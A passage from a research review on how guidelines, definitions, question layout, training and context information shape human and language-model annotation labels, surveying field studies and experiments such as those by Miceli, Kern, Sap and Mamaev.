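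Miceli and colleagues explain this deference with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as natural. Annotators mostly found the clients' labels self-evident, and they also believed that clients were entitled to decide. These attitudes probably call for different remedies, because asking annotators about their doubts may help if they have been deferring to the client, but not if they find the labels self-evident and have no doubts.

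Annotators also have good reasons to defer to the client. The client usually knows more about its product, and in one project it had collected the satellite images itself. If the labelling is prescriptive, the annotator's job is to apply the client's definition. Deferring is riskiest when the client has overlooked something and takes the lack of questions to mean that its instructions are sound.

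Annotation companies sometimes revise their clients' guidelines. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one expert said that clients often provide guidelines, "but we frequently revise them to improve efficiency". These revisions may not bring the labels any closer to the construct they are meant to measure. The study also found that information gets lost as work passes between the client, quality staff and annotators. Annotators may therefore follow some rules that the client never chose.

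### Instructions and accuracy scores on labour platforms

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data Production Dispositif*, extended the fieldwork to online platforms. They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews: 31 with Venezuelan platform workers, 10 with workers at an annotation company in Argentina, 6 with managers of other annotation companies and 8 with developers. The study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because it draws on the same Buenos Aires company and repeats Eva's remarks about differing interpretations. Its new evidence comes mainly from the documents and the platforms.

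Annotators following one document had to label the race of people in photographs as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous. These American categories made little sense to many of the Latin American annotators. Another document offered "male", "female" and "other", but reserved "other" for boxes that contained no face, so annotators who could not tell a person's sex still had to choose one. Annotators could not add or change labels on any of the platforms studied, so even a complete record of the labels they chose would not have shown this kind of doubt.

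Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator, described a task on hateful posts. He said the developer would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently, and marked answers wrong if they differed from its own view. Gonzalo may have understood what counts as hateful better than the person who wrote the guideline, in which case the check penalised him for it. His account does not show how many posts this affected.

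According to Miceli and Posada, the platforms scored annotators in three ways: by giving them the same item again later, by comparing their answers with labels prepared in advance, and by comparing their answers with the most common answer from other annotators. The evidence for this last method comes partly from earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical Turk. An annotator with a well-founded objection to a rule could fail both the comparison with prepared labels and the comparison with other annotators.

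Some instructions warned that the developer would ban annotators who gave poor answers and would not pay them. A ban could mean losing a relatively high income, since the Venezuelan annotators earned about 20 dollars a week on average and put the national minimum wage at about 1 dollar a month. The obstacles to feedback varied by platform. On one, an annotator called Juan believed that even asking a question in the official chat channel could lead to a ban, while another let annotators comment on the results they were evaluating.

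Annotators also helped one another by writing guides in Spanish that translated the instructions, explained the categories and gave advice on avoiding bans. The guides were useful because two platforms provided instructions only in English and a third used faulty automatic translations. But many of the guides also helped annotators give the same answers as the majority. A mistake in such a guide can become a shared error that the developer did not cause.

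One platform that labelled images for self-driving cars trained annotators in unpaid week-long courses called "boot camps". An annotator named Cecilia recalled the advice to "think like a machine and not like a human". Her trainers reasonably argued that if an annotator labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car may learn to treat it as one. This argument holds as long as the developer has thought of the right categories. One set of instructions for road scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying there, until the developer added a label for them. Developers do therefore fix some gaps, although Miceli and Posada do not report who noticed this one.

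### How developers judge the work

A developer is more likely to find such gaps if it treats unexpected labels as possible evidence against its guideline. Dean, an engineer at the Berlin firm, instead told Miceli and Posada that noise is "what doesn't fit your guidelines" and that the guidelines came from the business requirements.

Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people in the United States who had commissioned work on such platforms, 38 for research and 14 for commercial products. Some treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Others compared the work with their own labels. One relied partly on a subjective impression of whether an annotator's labels were consistently good.

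The interviewees also set different entry requirements. One accepted annotators with an approval rating above 95 per cent from earlier tasks, while others required 98 or 99 per cent. The minimum number of earlier tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Rothschild and colleagues argue that such proxies for quality are unreliable, because each developer applies them differently, and lack validity, because nobody has shown that they measure good work. For example, a minimum time per task may exclude the most practised annotators along with the careless ones.

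The interviewees rarely thought about the people who had produced the data unless the data looked bad, and then they blamed cheating or careless workers, whom some called "bad actors". This explanation leaves out the possibility that the guideline was unclear or wrong. However, the interviewers asked mainly about crowdsourcing and the interviewees' views of workers, so some developers may have doubted their own instructions without saying so. Interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do.

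### How training can create agreement

Survey researchers train coders to sort answers to open-ended questions into categories, much as annotators label comments. Fragments of a transcript from one training session show that the coders learned practical rules for deciding cases, which the written instructions neither contained nor justified. These rules may help explain why training raises agreement, which survey researchers and others usually attribute to a better understanding of the instructions. Higher agreement may therefore be an artefact of the training, and the researcher must still show that the coding is valid.

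Suppose the video company's guideline does not mention sarcasm, and 80 of its 1,000 comments are sarcastic. Before training, each annotator marks a random half of these comments as abusive, so any two annotators disagree on about 40. At a calibration session, an annotator asks about the comment "Nice work, genius". The trainer finds no answer in the guideline but needs to settle the case, so the trainer says the team normally does not mark sarcasm as abusive. The annotators apply this to the next example, the trainer approves, and from then on they agree on all 80 comments.

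Whether the labels have improved depends on how many of the 80 sarcastic comments are hostile. Before the session, each annotator labelled about 40 of them wrongly. The new rule raises that number to 60 if 60 of the comments are hostile, and lowers it to 20 if only 20 are. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, and the company may credit the increase to a guideline that doesn't mention sarcasm, so later readers won't find the rule there.

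A transcript of a single session shows that this can happen, but not how often. Unwritten rules also do not necessarily make labels worse, since an experienced trainer may know the construct well and fill a gap in the guideline sensibly. The company could then add the rule to the guideline, with the trainer's reason, so that others can challenge it.

Coders can also create agreement deliberately. On one research project in the 1960s or earlier, coders who considered the category scheme inadequate conspired to reach a reliability coefficient of 0.70 on checking days so that the research could continue. The coefficient hid their doubts from the scheme's designers, who needed to know about them.

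### In defence of standardisation

Miceli and colleagues object to standards that serve only profit, but state that they do not consider standardisation "fundamentally harmful". Annotators were often glad of clear instructions and few categories, especially when deadlines were short. The petrol station team found its freedom stressful, and Elisabeth said they were not used to "this kind of ambiguity". On platforms that ban people for wrong answers, annotators can also lose their income because of a vague instruction.

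Written rules are also open to challenge, as Röttger and colleagues argued. Miceli and colleagues could criticise the ethnic categories in the face project because the client had put them in an email. But the client in the car damage project asked the researchers not to publish its labels and commands, which it considered a strategic advantage.

Miceli and colleagues propose that dataset documentation should record who devised the categories, who resolved discrepancies and who decided whether labels were correct. Miceli and Posada found that the Buenos Aires company already kept records of changes to instructions, partly to protect itself if a client complained. Such records can prove that annotators followed the instructions and could help an auditor trace a faulty rule to its author. In *Ethics of Data Work* (2025), Yang, Strippel and colleagues recommended that academic researchers treat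 the people who label their data as collaborators and "experts in their own work practices". This could encourage annotators to report faulty rules, but the recommendation came from focus groups and workshops, not from a test of its effect on labels.

None of the field studies measured how many labels changed because of training, review or deference, or whether the changes brought the labels closer to the construct. The effect may have varied greatly by project. Ali's sessions on car damage may well have produced more accurate outlines. In the face project, the annotators already found the categories obvious, so training and review may have changed few labels, and any bias would have come mainly from the client's list. To measure the effect of an alignment meeting, a company would have to save the labels annotators assigned before it, have them label the same pictures again afterwards, and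 ask people who had not attended to judge both sets against the project's purpose.

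## Experiments on how instructions and questions change the labels

In the field studies, projects differed in many ways besides the client's wording. An experiment can isolate the effect of the wording by giving similar groups of annotators the same items with different instructions. If the labels then differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions caused the difference.

When developers pay annotators to write data, such as questions about a passage or one side of a conversation, the wording of the instructions can turn up in the text they produce. This doesn't happen when annotators label comments, because they can only choose a category.

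### When annotators write the data

In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) traced the word "like" from a guideline into CCPE-M, a dataset of conversations about films between users and a digital assistant played by a trained person. Forms of "like" made up 20 of the 324 words in the assistants' guideline and appeared in more than half of its sentences. The assistants used "like" in their opening turn in 72 per cent of the conversations, and when they did, 58 per cent of users repeated it in their first reply.

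People often say "like" when they talk about films, so some of this would have happened anyway. To test the effect of a question's wording directly, Hansen and Søgaard collected 120 written answers to a question about a favourite film. The question used "like", "love" or "prefer", with 40 answers for each verb, and people were much more likely to use a verb if it had been in their question.

Hansen and Søgaard also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise statements of preference in the conversations. It reached an F1 score of 79.1 out of 100 on the original test sentences. Replacing "like" with "am out of this world passionate about" lowered the score by 5.3 points, the largest drop among four replacements, but such an odd phrase might lower a model's score for other reasons. Replacing "like" with "love" lowered it by only about a quarter of a point.

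On 211 sentences from Reddit film discussions, the score was 13.2 points lower than on the original test. Hansen and Søgaard then replaced some of the "likes" in the training data with other expressions and retrained the model. This recovered 4.5 of the 5.3 points but only 1.6 of the 13.2 lost on Reddit. They had changed only about a fifth of the verbs, so replacing more might have recovered more. But most of the loss on Reddit probably has other causes, such as the difference between spoken conversation and written comments.

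The order of instructions can matter as well as their wording. For Taskmaster-1, a dataset that includes conversations about booking film tickets, the developers used two guidelines that listed the booking details in opposite orders. The film came up before the city in 75 per cent of conversations under the guideline that listed it first, and in 57 per cent under the other. However, the film came up before the name of the theatre in 88 per cent of conversations under one guideline and 86 per cent under the other, even though the guidelines reversed that order too. Perhaps people follow the guideline's order only where they have no strong habit of their own.

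Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same kind of copying in 14 datasets used to test language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues searched the examples by hand for the most common word pattern, such as "How long" followed by a verb like "did" or "was", and counted how often it occurred in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7 per cent of the examples and 60.5 per cent of the collected items.

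Some of the patterns, such as "What is", are ordinary ways to begin a question, so these figures alone do not prove copying. Parmar and colleagues have better evidence from two datasets, where they compared instructions with and without examples. The dominant pattern was much less common without examples. In five of the datasets, the pattern was even more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the instructions. In Quoref, one of the five, 36 per cent of the examples used a particular wording to ask for a name, compared with almost 60 per cent of the collected questions.

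Copied patterns can make a model look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained the language model T5 on full training sets, the smaller version scored about 7 per cent lower on test items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger version scored under 3 per cent lower. When the training data contained only items with the pattern, the gaps grew to 24.5 per cent for the smaller version and 8.3 per cent for the larger, so a larger model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

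The guideline that introduced "like" into the film conversations was part of the assistants' training, so better training would not have kept the word out. Double-labelling would not have helped either, because a second person who reads "I like Terminator 2" will correctly confirm that it states a preference, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong with a question that begins "How long". Each item is acceptable on its own, so the fault shows only when someone counts patterns across the dataset. Parmar and colleagues recommend counting them during collection and showing each writer a different random selection of examples. Adding examples may not be enough, since the datasets in which writers exaggerated the pattern already had relatively many.

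### Competing definitions

In labelling tasks, the developer defines what belongs in a category. *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared four published guidelines for finding arguments in text. The loosest accepted any opinionated claim about the topic, while the strictest required evidence that clearly supported or opposed a position. The researchers recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups of similar size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person labelled about ten of 600 sentences on cloning or the minimum wage, so that every sentence received a label from each group under each guideline.

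As expected, annotators found the fewest arguments under the strictest guideline. Under three of the four guidelines, men and conservatives marked more sentences as arguments than women and liberals did, and conservative men stood out most. Under the loosest guideline, these differences were not significant. The groups still agreed poorly about which sentences contained arguments, so a developer who chose that guideline to make the totals more similar would not remove the disagreement between groups.

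Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences with older labels and tested it against the new ones. Its F1 score varied by 0.11 to 0.13 between guidelines for any one group of annotators, but by at most 0.04 between groups using the same guideline. With labels from liberal women, for example, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. Part of this range may arise because F1 tends to be lower when positive labels are rarer. Still, the same model can score considerably better or worse depending on which definition of an argument the annotators were given.

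The annotators in this experiment had a written guideline but no practice or feedback. Training might have narrowed the gaps between groups by making everyone apply the developer's chosen guideline more uniformly, but it could not have shown that another reasonable definition would have produced a different dataset. Double-labelling could expose the differences between groups, but only if the two annotators came from different groups, since people who shared a gender or a political orientation agreed most.

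Some fields define the same term in several ways. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, they wrote three conceptually different definitions, each in a short and a long version. Every participant saw one definition of each kind and rated six articles from a pool of 300 on a six-point scale.

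Ratings of linguistic bias clearly depended on which concept the definition described. They averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned the way grammar presents who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The largest differences between concepts were smaller for the other kinds of bias, at about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for political and context bias. The length of the definition affected only the ratings of linguistic bias, which were about a quarter of a point higher with longer definitions.

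Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, while the length of definitions had a weak effect in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues. The detailed hate-speech guideline was probably effective because it settled borderline cases. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions only explained the same idea at greater length, without settling such cases.

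Participants found all 24 definitions about equally clear, so misunderstanding did not cause the differences in ratings between definitions. People who used the same definition agreed only modestly (an alpha of 0.39), and more training would presumably have made their ratings more consistent. But their ratings would then have followed that definition more closely, and the gap between definitions could have grown. Double-labelling would have detected the inconsistency but not the gap, because both annotators would have had the same definition.

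### The same definition on different screens

A developer can change the labels without changing the definitions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five versions of a labelling task with 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and could look up the definitions at any time. The versions differed only in how the questions were arranged. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

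| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

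Annotators applied each label least often when both questions appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Among annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, those given a label in the first round applied it more often than those given it in the second. This fits Beck's dissertation, which found that annotators became slightly less likely to apply either label as the task went on. Order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, where annotators labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second.

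The effect on trained models was modest. Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each version and tested all five on the combined labels from every version. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative items) was 0.772 for the model trained on one-screen labels and between 0.792 and 0.802 for the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from another, which suggests that they had not simply learned the labelling habits that a particular screen encouraged.

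Everyone had the same training, so a tutorial with definitions is evidently not enough to prevent these differences. More intensive training might do better, but the experiment did not test it. Collecting three labels per tweet did not help, because all three annotators had used the same screen. A developer who gives different annotators different screens can at least measure the effect of the design. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) supports mixing designs for another task, in which annotators label how one piece of text relates to the next. Annotators identified certain relations better with each of the two question designs, and models benefited from data collected with both.

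### Asking about features or about rules

To find out whether a comment breaks its policy, the video company could ask annotators directly. It could also ask them whether the comment contains a slur, a threat or an insult, and use a program to apply the policy to their answers. The second method seems more objective, and logically the two should give the same result.

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (*Science Advances*), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that asking people whether an item has prohibited features produces different labels from asking whether it breaks a rule. They wrote four simple codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and an item counted as a violation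 if they found any of the three. Another group read the code, judged whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item in each condition.

People found fewer violations when asked whether an item broke the rule than when asked about its features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two questions gave significantly different results for 3.5 per cent of individual comments and 37.8 per cent of individual meals. The share was 63.3 per cent among the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

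The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues gave another group the feature questions along with the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. They tested this because people who saw the code might have known more about the situation, and a skirt may count as short at the office but not at a party. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference. Asking for the reasons before or after the judgement also made no significant difference. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, since a wrong accusation can harm someone.

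Models trained on the feature answers predicted too many violations. This reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data would. However, the comparison treats people's direct judgements of the rule as correct, which Balagopalan and colleagues defend because the model is meant to reproduce human judgement. A developer that wants a strict and literal rule could reasonably prefer the feature answers, but should not then present the result as what people would have decided.

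Using twenty annotators per item, far more than most developers can afford, did not eliminate the difference between the answers to the two questions. Adding annotators makes the average answer to each question more precise, but it does not bring the two averages closer together. Training might help with the disputed cases if it taught all annotators how much sugar counts as "high", but the developer would still have to choose that threshold, and the choice would affect the labels.

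### Better instructions or more checks

The experiments so far concern matters of judgement, but for some image tasks experts can supply a widely accepted reference, and researchers can test whether instructions bring annotators closer to it. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) compared instructions with different levels of detail, using 14,040 images labelled by 156 professional annotators and 708 crowdworkers. Adding example pictures significantly improved the labels, but longer text without pictures did not.

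*Quality Assured* (2024) tests whether a company's internal checks can make up for poor instructions. Four annotation companies outlined objects in images, with and without a check by their own staff. When the checkers had only minimal written instructions, the check did not substantially improve the outlines. With fuller instructions, the typical overlap with the reference outlines did not change at two companies and improved by less than 2 per cent at the other two. Annotators who had good instructions with pictures did far better than annotators who had poor instructions and whose work was checked.

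This is probably because a checker can hardly correct an outline without knowing more than the annotator about where it should go. The two studies also complicate the warning about examples in writing tasks. Examples work because annotators follow them, which helps if the developer chose them well. But a picture illustrating a mistaken standard would presumably spread the mistake just as effectively.

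### When a language model does the labelling

Developers now often have a language model label the data, with the guideline included in its prompt. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) gave models guidelines written for human annotators. On every dataset, the models performed substantially better than with only a minimal task description in the prompt. Models therefore use the guideline, so they can also reproduce its flaws.

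Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested how strongly labels depend on the definition. They had three large language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing the rules. For every concept and model, switching definitions changed more labels on average than rewording did. The averages ranged from 2.9 to 61.0 per cent of labels for switching and from 1.4 to 22.2 per cent for rewording.

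The figure of 61 per cent is misleading because it comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which gave whole batches of up to 50 possible fake-news claims the same label, so a switch could change every label in a batch at once. The results for protest are almost as striking and make more sense. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, counted 9.1 per cent of 3,249 texts as protests under one definition and 68.6 per cent under another. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that required three participants and rejected it under one that required 50.

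Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases of protest, so a random sample would probably show smaller differences. For hate speech, switching definitions changed only 2.9 to 5.0 per cent of labels on average, depending on the model. The models found hate speech in at most 3.3 per cent of the texts, so few labels could change, and the small effect does not show that the definitions are interchangeable.

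Training would not have removed these differences, because the models were already following the definitions. In a separate check, each model correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the definitions of protest and assassination. When the publisher of one protest definition issued a new edition that excluded labour strikes, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

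Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8.4 to 28.1 percentage points compared with other phrasings of the same request, while replacing words with synonyms had little effect. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that this sensitivity occurs especially in tasks that require interpretation. A human annotator might alert the developer to a confusing sentence by asking about it, but a model will usually just return a label.

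Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, repeated the experiment on screen design with seven language models and the same 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions constant across 12 versions of the task, which differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. Each model labelled all the tweets three times in each version.

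The models were very consistent when they repeated the same version of the prompt (median kappa 0.91), but less so when the version changed (0.76). Showing six tweets at once reduced the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. A developer that runs the same prompt twice, the nearest equivalent to double-labelling with a single model, would see the high kappa but not the variation between versions and models.

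Testing the questions on people first would not reliably predict how a model will respond. When the two questions appeared together, people labelled about 6 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, but the models labelled 2.7 points more. Reiter and colleagues also found that the models' results varied more between versions than people's did, although the two groups did not receive exactly the same versions.

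Comparing two different models is a stronger check than running one model repeatedly, but both may make the same error. Wessel and colleagues gave their 24 definitions of media bias to four models, and in almost every comparison the choice of concept changed the models' ratings more than people's. The ratings by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.82), while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Some of this difference arises because people rated inconsistently even under the same definition, which limits how well any other ratings can correlate with theirs. A developer that saw only the two models' agreement could still easily overestimate how closely they matched human judgement.

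Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable versions of a task before relying on a model's labels, and Mamaev and colleagues suggest reporting how many labels change when the definition changes. If the video company used a model, it could compare its slur rule with a definition based on hostility without hiring a second group of annotators, but someone would still have to think of that definition.

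## Experiments and comparisons on training and context

Most annotators in these experiments had written instructions but little or no practice. Developers who have the resources also run practice sessions, correct mistakes and explain where the material comes from. The usual argument for this is that trained annotators agree more often.

### How training affects agreement

Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies of three language tasks: deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, marking stress and intonation in recorded speech, and transcribing speech sounds. Trained annotators agreed on 81 per cent of items on average, and untrained annotators on 70 per cent. Where a study gave enough detail, Bayerl and Paul also separated intensive training (two days or more, or training described in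 words such as "extensive") from light training (a day or less, or a short introduction).

| Training | Studies | Agreement figures | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training | 22 | 120 | 81% |
| Intensive | 5 | 28 | 86% |
| Light | 7 | 40 | 75% |
| None | 11 | 32 | 70% |

Light training, such as a short introduction, seems to achieve little on some tasks. For stress and intonation, agreement was 83 per cent with no training or light training, and 93 per cent with intensive training. For speech sounds, average agreement was 26 per cent with no training, 67 per cent with light training and 78 per cent with intensive training. Training made no significant difference for word meanings, probably because very few of those studies had trained their annotators.

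These figures compare different studies, not annotators randomly assigned to more or less training, so the studies with training may also have differed in other ways that raise agreement. For example, average agreement was 86 per cent in projects that produced labels for automatic systems and 74 per cent in studies of reliability itself, which often used untrained annotators. Agreement also tended to be higher with fewer categories, partly because Bayerl and Paul used plain percentages, which do not correct for chance agreement.

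Selective reporting could exaggerate the effect further. A team that needs 80 per cent agreement may keep training its annotators until they reach it, and may not publish a lower figure. Only about a third of the studies reported whether any training had taken place, and about one in eight of those gave a precise amount. Training still plausibly raises agreement, since detailed guidelines raised it considerably in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but the size of training's effect is much less certain.

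Higher agreement does not show that the labels are right. Bayerl and Paul compared experts with novices, who were mostly linguistics students. In studies of stress and intonation, groups of experts and groups of novices each agreed on 87 per cent of items, while mixed groups agreed on 78 per cent. Each group was consistent by its own standard, but Bayerl and Paul could not tell whose standard was better. They point out that a novice's reading may be just as valid if the research concerns how ordinary speakers understand language.

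They therefore recommend using annotators with similar expertise and intensive training to raise agreement, but mixing experts and non-experts to find weaknesses in a labelling scheme early on. A developer that wants only a high agreement figure has no reason to follow the second recommendation, even though it is the one that might expose the developer's own mistakes.

Training may also wear off. Bayerl and Paul cite a study of ratings of nasal speech in which experienced listeners without training were more reliable than inexperienced listeners with it. They advise developers to check agreement repeatedly and retrain annotators at intervals. Retraining reinforces whatever standard annotators are taught, even a bad one.

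### Avoiding errors or learning a standard

Psychologists who study how people rate one another's performance distinguish two kinds of rater training. One teaches raters to avoid typical errors, such as being too lenient or letting one strong impression affect the whole rating. The other teaches a common standard by having raters practise on examples while a trainer corrects them until their ratings match reference scores.

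Training annotators to a common standard can work well against their bias. Suppose an annotator at the video company marks all criticism of his own religion as abusive. Ten practice comments with the correct answers may teach him what the company counts as abusive, whereas a general warning against partiality may not, because he does not think he is partial.

The measured effect of training depends on who wrote the reference answers. Suppose the company trains annotators on 100 practice comments, ten of which are friendly but contain a slur. A new annotator correctly judges whether each comment is hostile, but she scores only 90 per cent because the answer key counts any comment with a slur as hostile. After training she scores 100 per cent. The company records a ten-point improvement, although her accuracy at judging hostility has fallen from 100 to 90 per cent.

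Training annotators to avoid errors would be less likely to have this effect. If a trainer warns annotators not to judge a whole comment by a single word, that advice conflicts with the slur rule, and an attentive annotator might ask which to follow. But this kind of training leaves annotators without a shared answer in borderline cases, so a company that measures success by agreement or by scores on its own answer key will tend to prefer the common standard.

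### Telling annotators who wrote a post

Annotators can also make mistakes because they lack information. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Some expressions that sound rude to outsiders are harmless in AAE. A public tool for detecting toxic language scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent for toxicity and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95 per cent.

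In two widely used datasets, crowdworkers were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it was in AAE. Sap and colleagues trained a model on each dataset. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, one model marked 46.3 per cent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. They assumed that tweets are on average no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms around swearing.

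Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Three separate groups of annotators labelled the tweets, with five labels per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its dialect, as estimated by a computer program. The third group saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. All annotators said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the results for AAE tweets.

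| Annotators saw | Annotators | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to the annotator: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race made them significantly less likely to label it offensive to anyone. The share of "yes" answers fell by 9.4 percentage points with the dialect and 12.4 points with the likely race, although about a quarter of the second fall was a shift to "maybe" rather than "no". Only the author's likely race significantly changed how offensive the annotators themselves found the tweets.

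The information about the author may have corrected a real misunderstanding. But both informed groups were also told in their instructions that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority" and that a particular word and suffix, which the instructions named, are harmless in AAE. The group that saw the author's likely race had worked examples too, including two sentences by Black authors that contained these expressions and were labelled "not toxic".

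Annotators could therefore work out which answer the researchers preferred. They also had a reason to give it, because the task page warned that people whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that some annotators changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment cannot show whether annotators answered differently because they understood the material better, wanted to give the preferred answer, or worried about how they would look.

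Sap and colleagues also had no trusted set of labels to compare the results with. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and no panel of AAE speakers judged the same tweets. The researchers report the effect only for AAE tweets, so the extra instructions might have made annotators more lenient about tweets in general. The change was probably an improvement, since linguists have documented the harmless uses. But the researchers supplied the assumption that produced it, and a developer with a mistaken belief about a dialect could presumably shift the labels in the same way.

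Information about commenters would not help the video company as long as it keeps its slur rule. An annotator may learn that a commenter is greeting a friend from the same community, but the guideline still requires the label "abusive". The company would first have to change the rule so that a comment's meaning in context decides the label. Even then, if its model receives only the text, the same words could carry different labels depending on the commenter, and the model could not tell the cases apart.

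### When context makes labels worse

Context can also introduce bias. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) argue that information about speakers may help an annotator recognise that seemingly offensive terms are harmless, but may also trigger prejudice and lead the annotator to mark a minority's conversation as hateful. They do not measure how often this happens.

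*Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which annotators knew which party had made a statement. They were more likely to label the same sentence as favourable to immigration if it came from a left-wing party and as hostile if it came from a populist right-wing party. The annotators had filled gaps in the text with what they already believed about the party.

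One remedy is to hide the party's name from annotators, the opposite of what Sap and colleagues did with race and dialect. The better choice depends on what the label should record. The speaker's background is part of the evidence if the label should record how a community would understand a post, but if it should record only what a sentence states, annotators may guess from the speaker's name instead. The developer makes this choice before any annotator sees the material, so a mistake affects every annotator.

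The information may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues inferred race from a program that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE. In a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, this estimate correlated only weakly (0.21) with being African American, partly because many African Americans write in AAE only sometimes or not at all. Sap and colleagues sensibly let annotators mark estimates that seemed wrong, but an annotator who sees one short tweet has little to judge by.

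### Warnings and predictions about other people

A developer can also ask annotators to watch for their own bias, instead of giving them facts about the author. The developer first has to know whether annotators' opinions affect their labels. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju propose a way to find out in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. They had crowdworkers look for bias in statements, asked for their opinions on the same topics and compared the two. They describe this measurement as a first step towards reducing the bias.

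The company could use the same comparison to test a warning, by telling half of its annotators that strong opinions can distort their judgement and checking whether labels depended less on opinions in that half. A weaker link would still be ambiguous, because some annotators might overcorrect and become too harsh on the side they support. The warning also directs annotators' attention to themselves, so someone who doubts the slur rule may conclude that the doubt is a personal bias and suppress it.

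Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked annotators to predict how other people would label an item, on the theory that such predictions depend less on the annotator's own politics. Across two experiments, 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans read short statements on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage, and rated from 0 to 1 whether each was an argument, using a definition that everyone received. In the first experiment, participants then estimated the average rating from about 1,000 others, half from each party.

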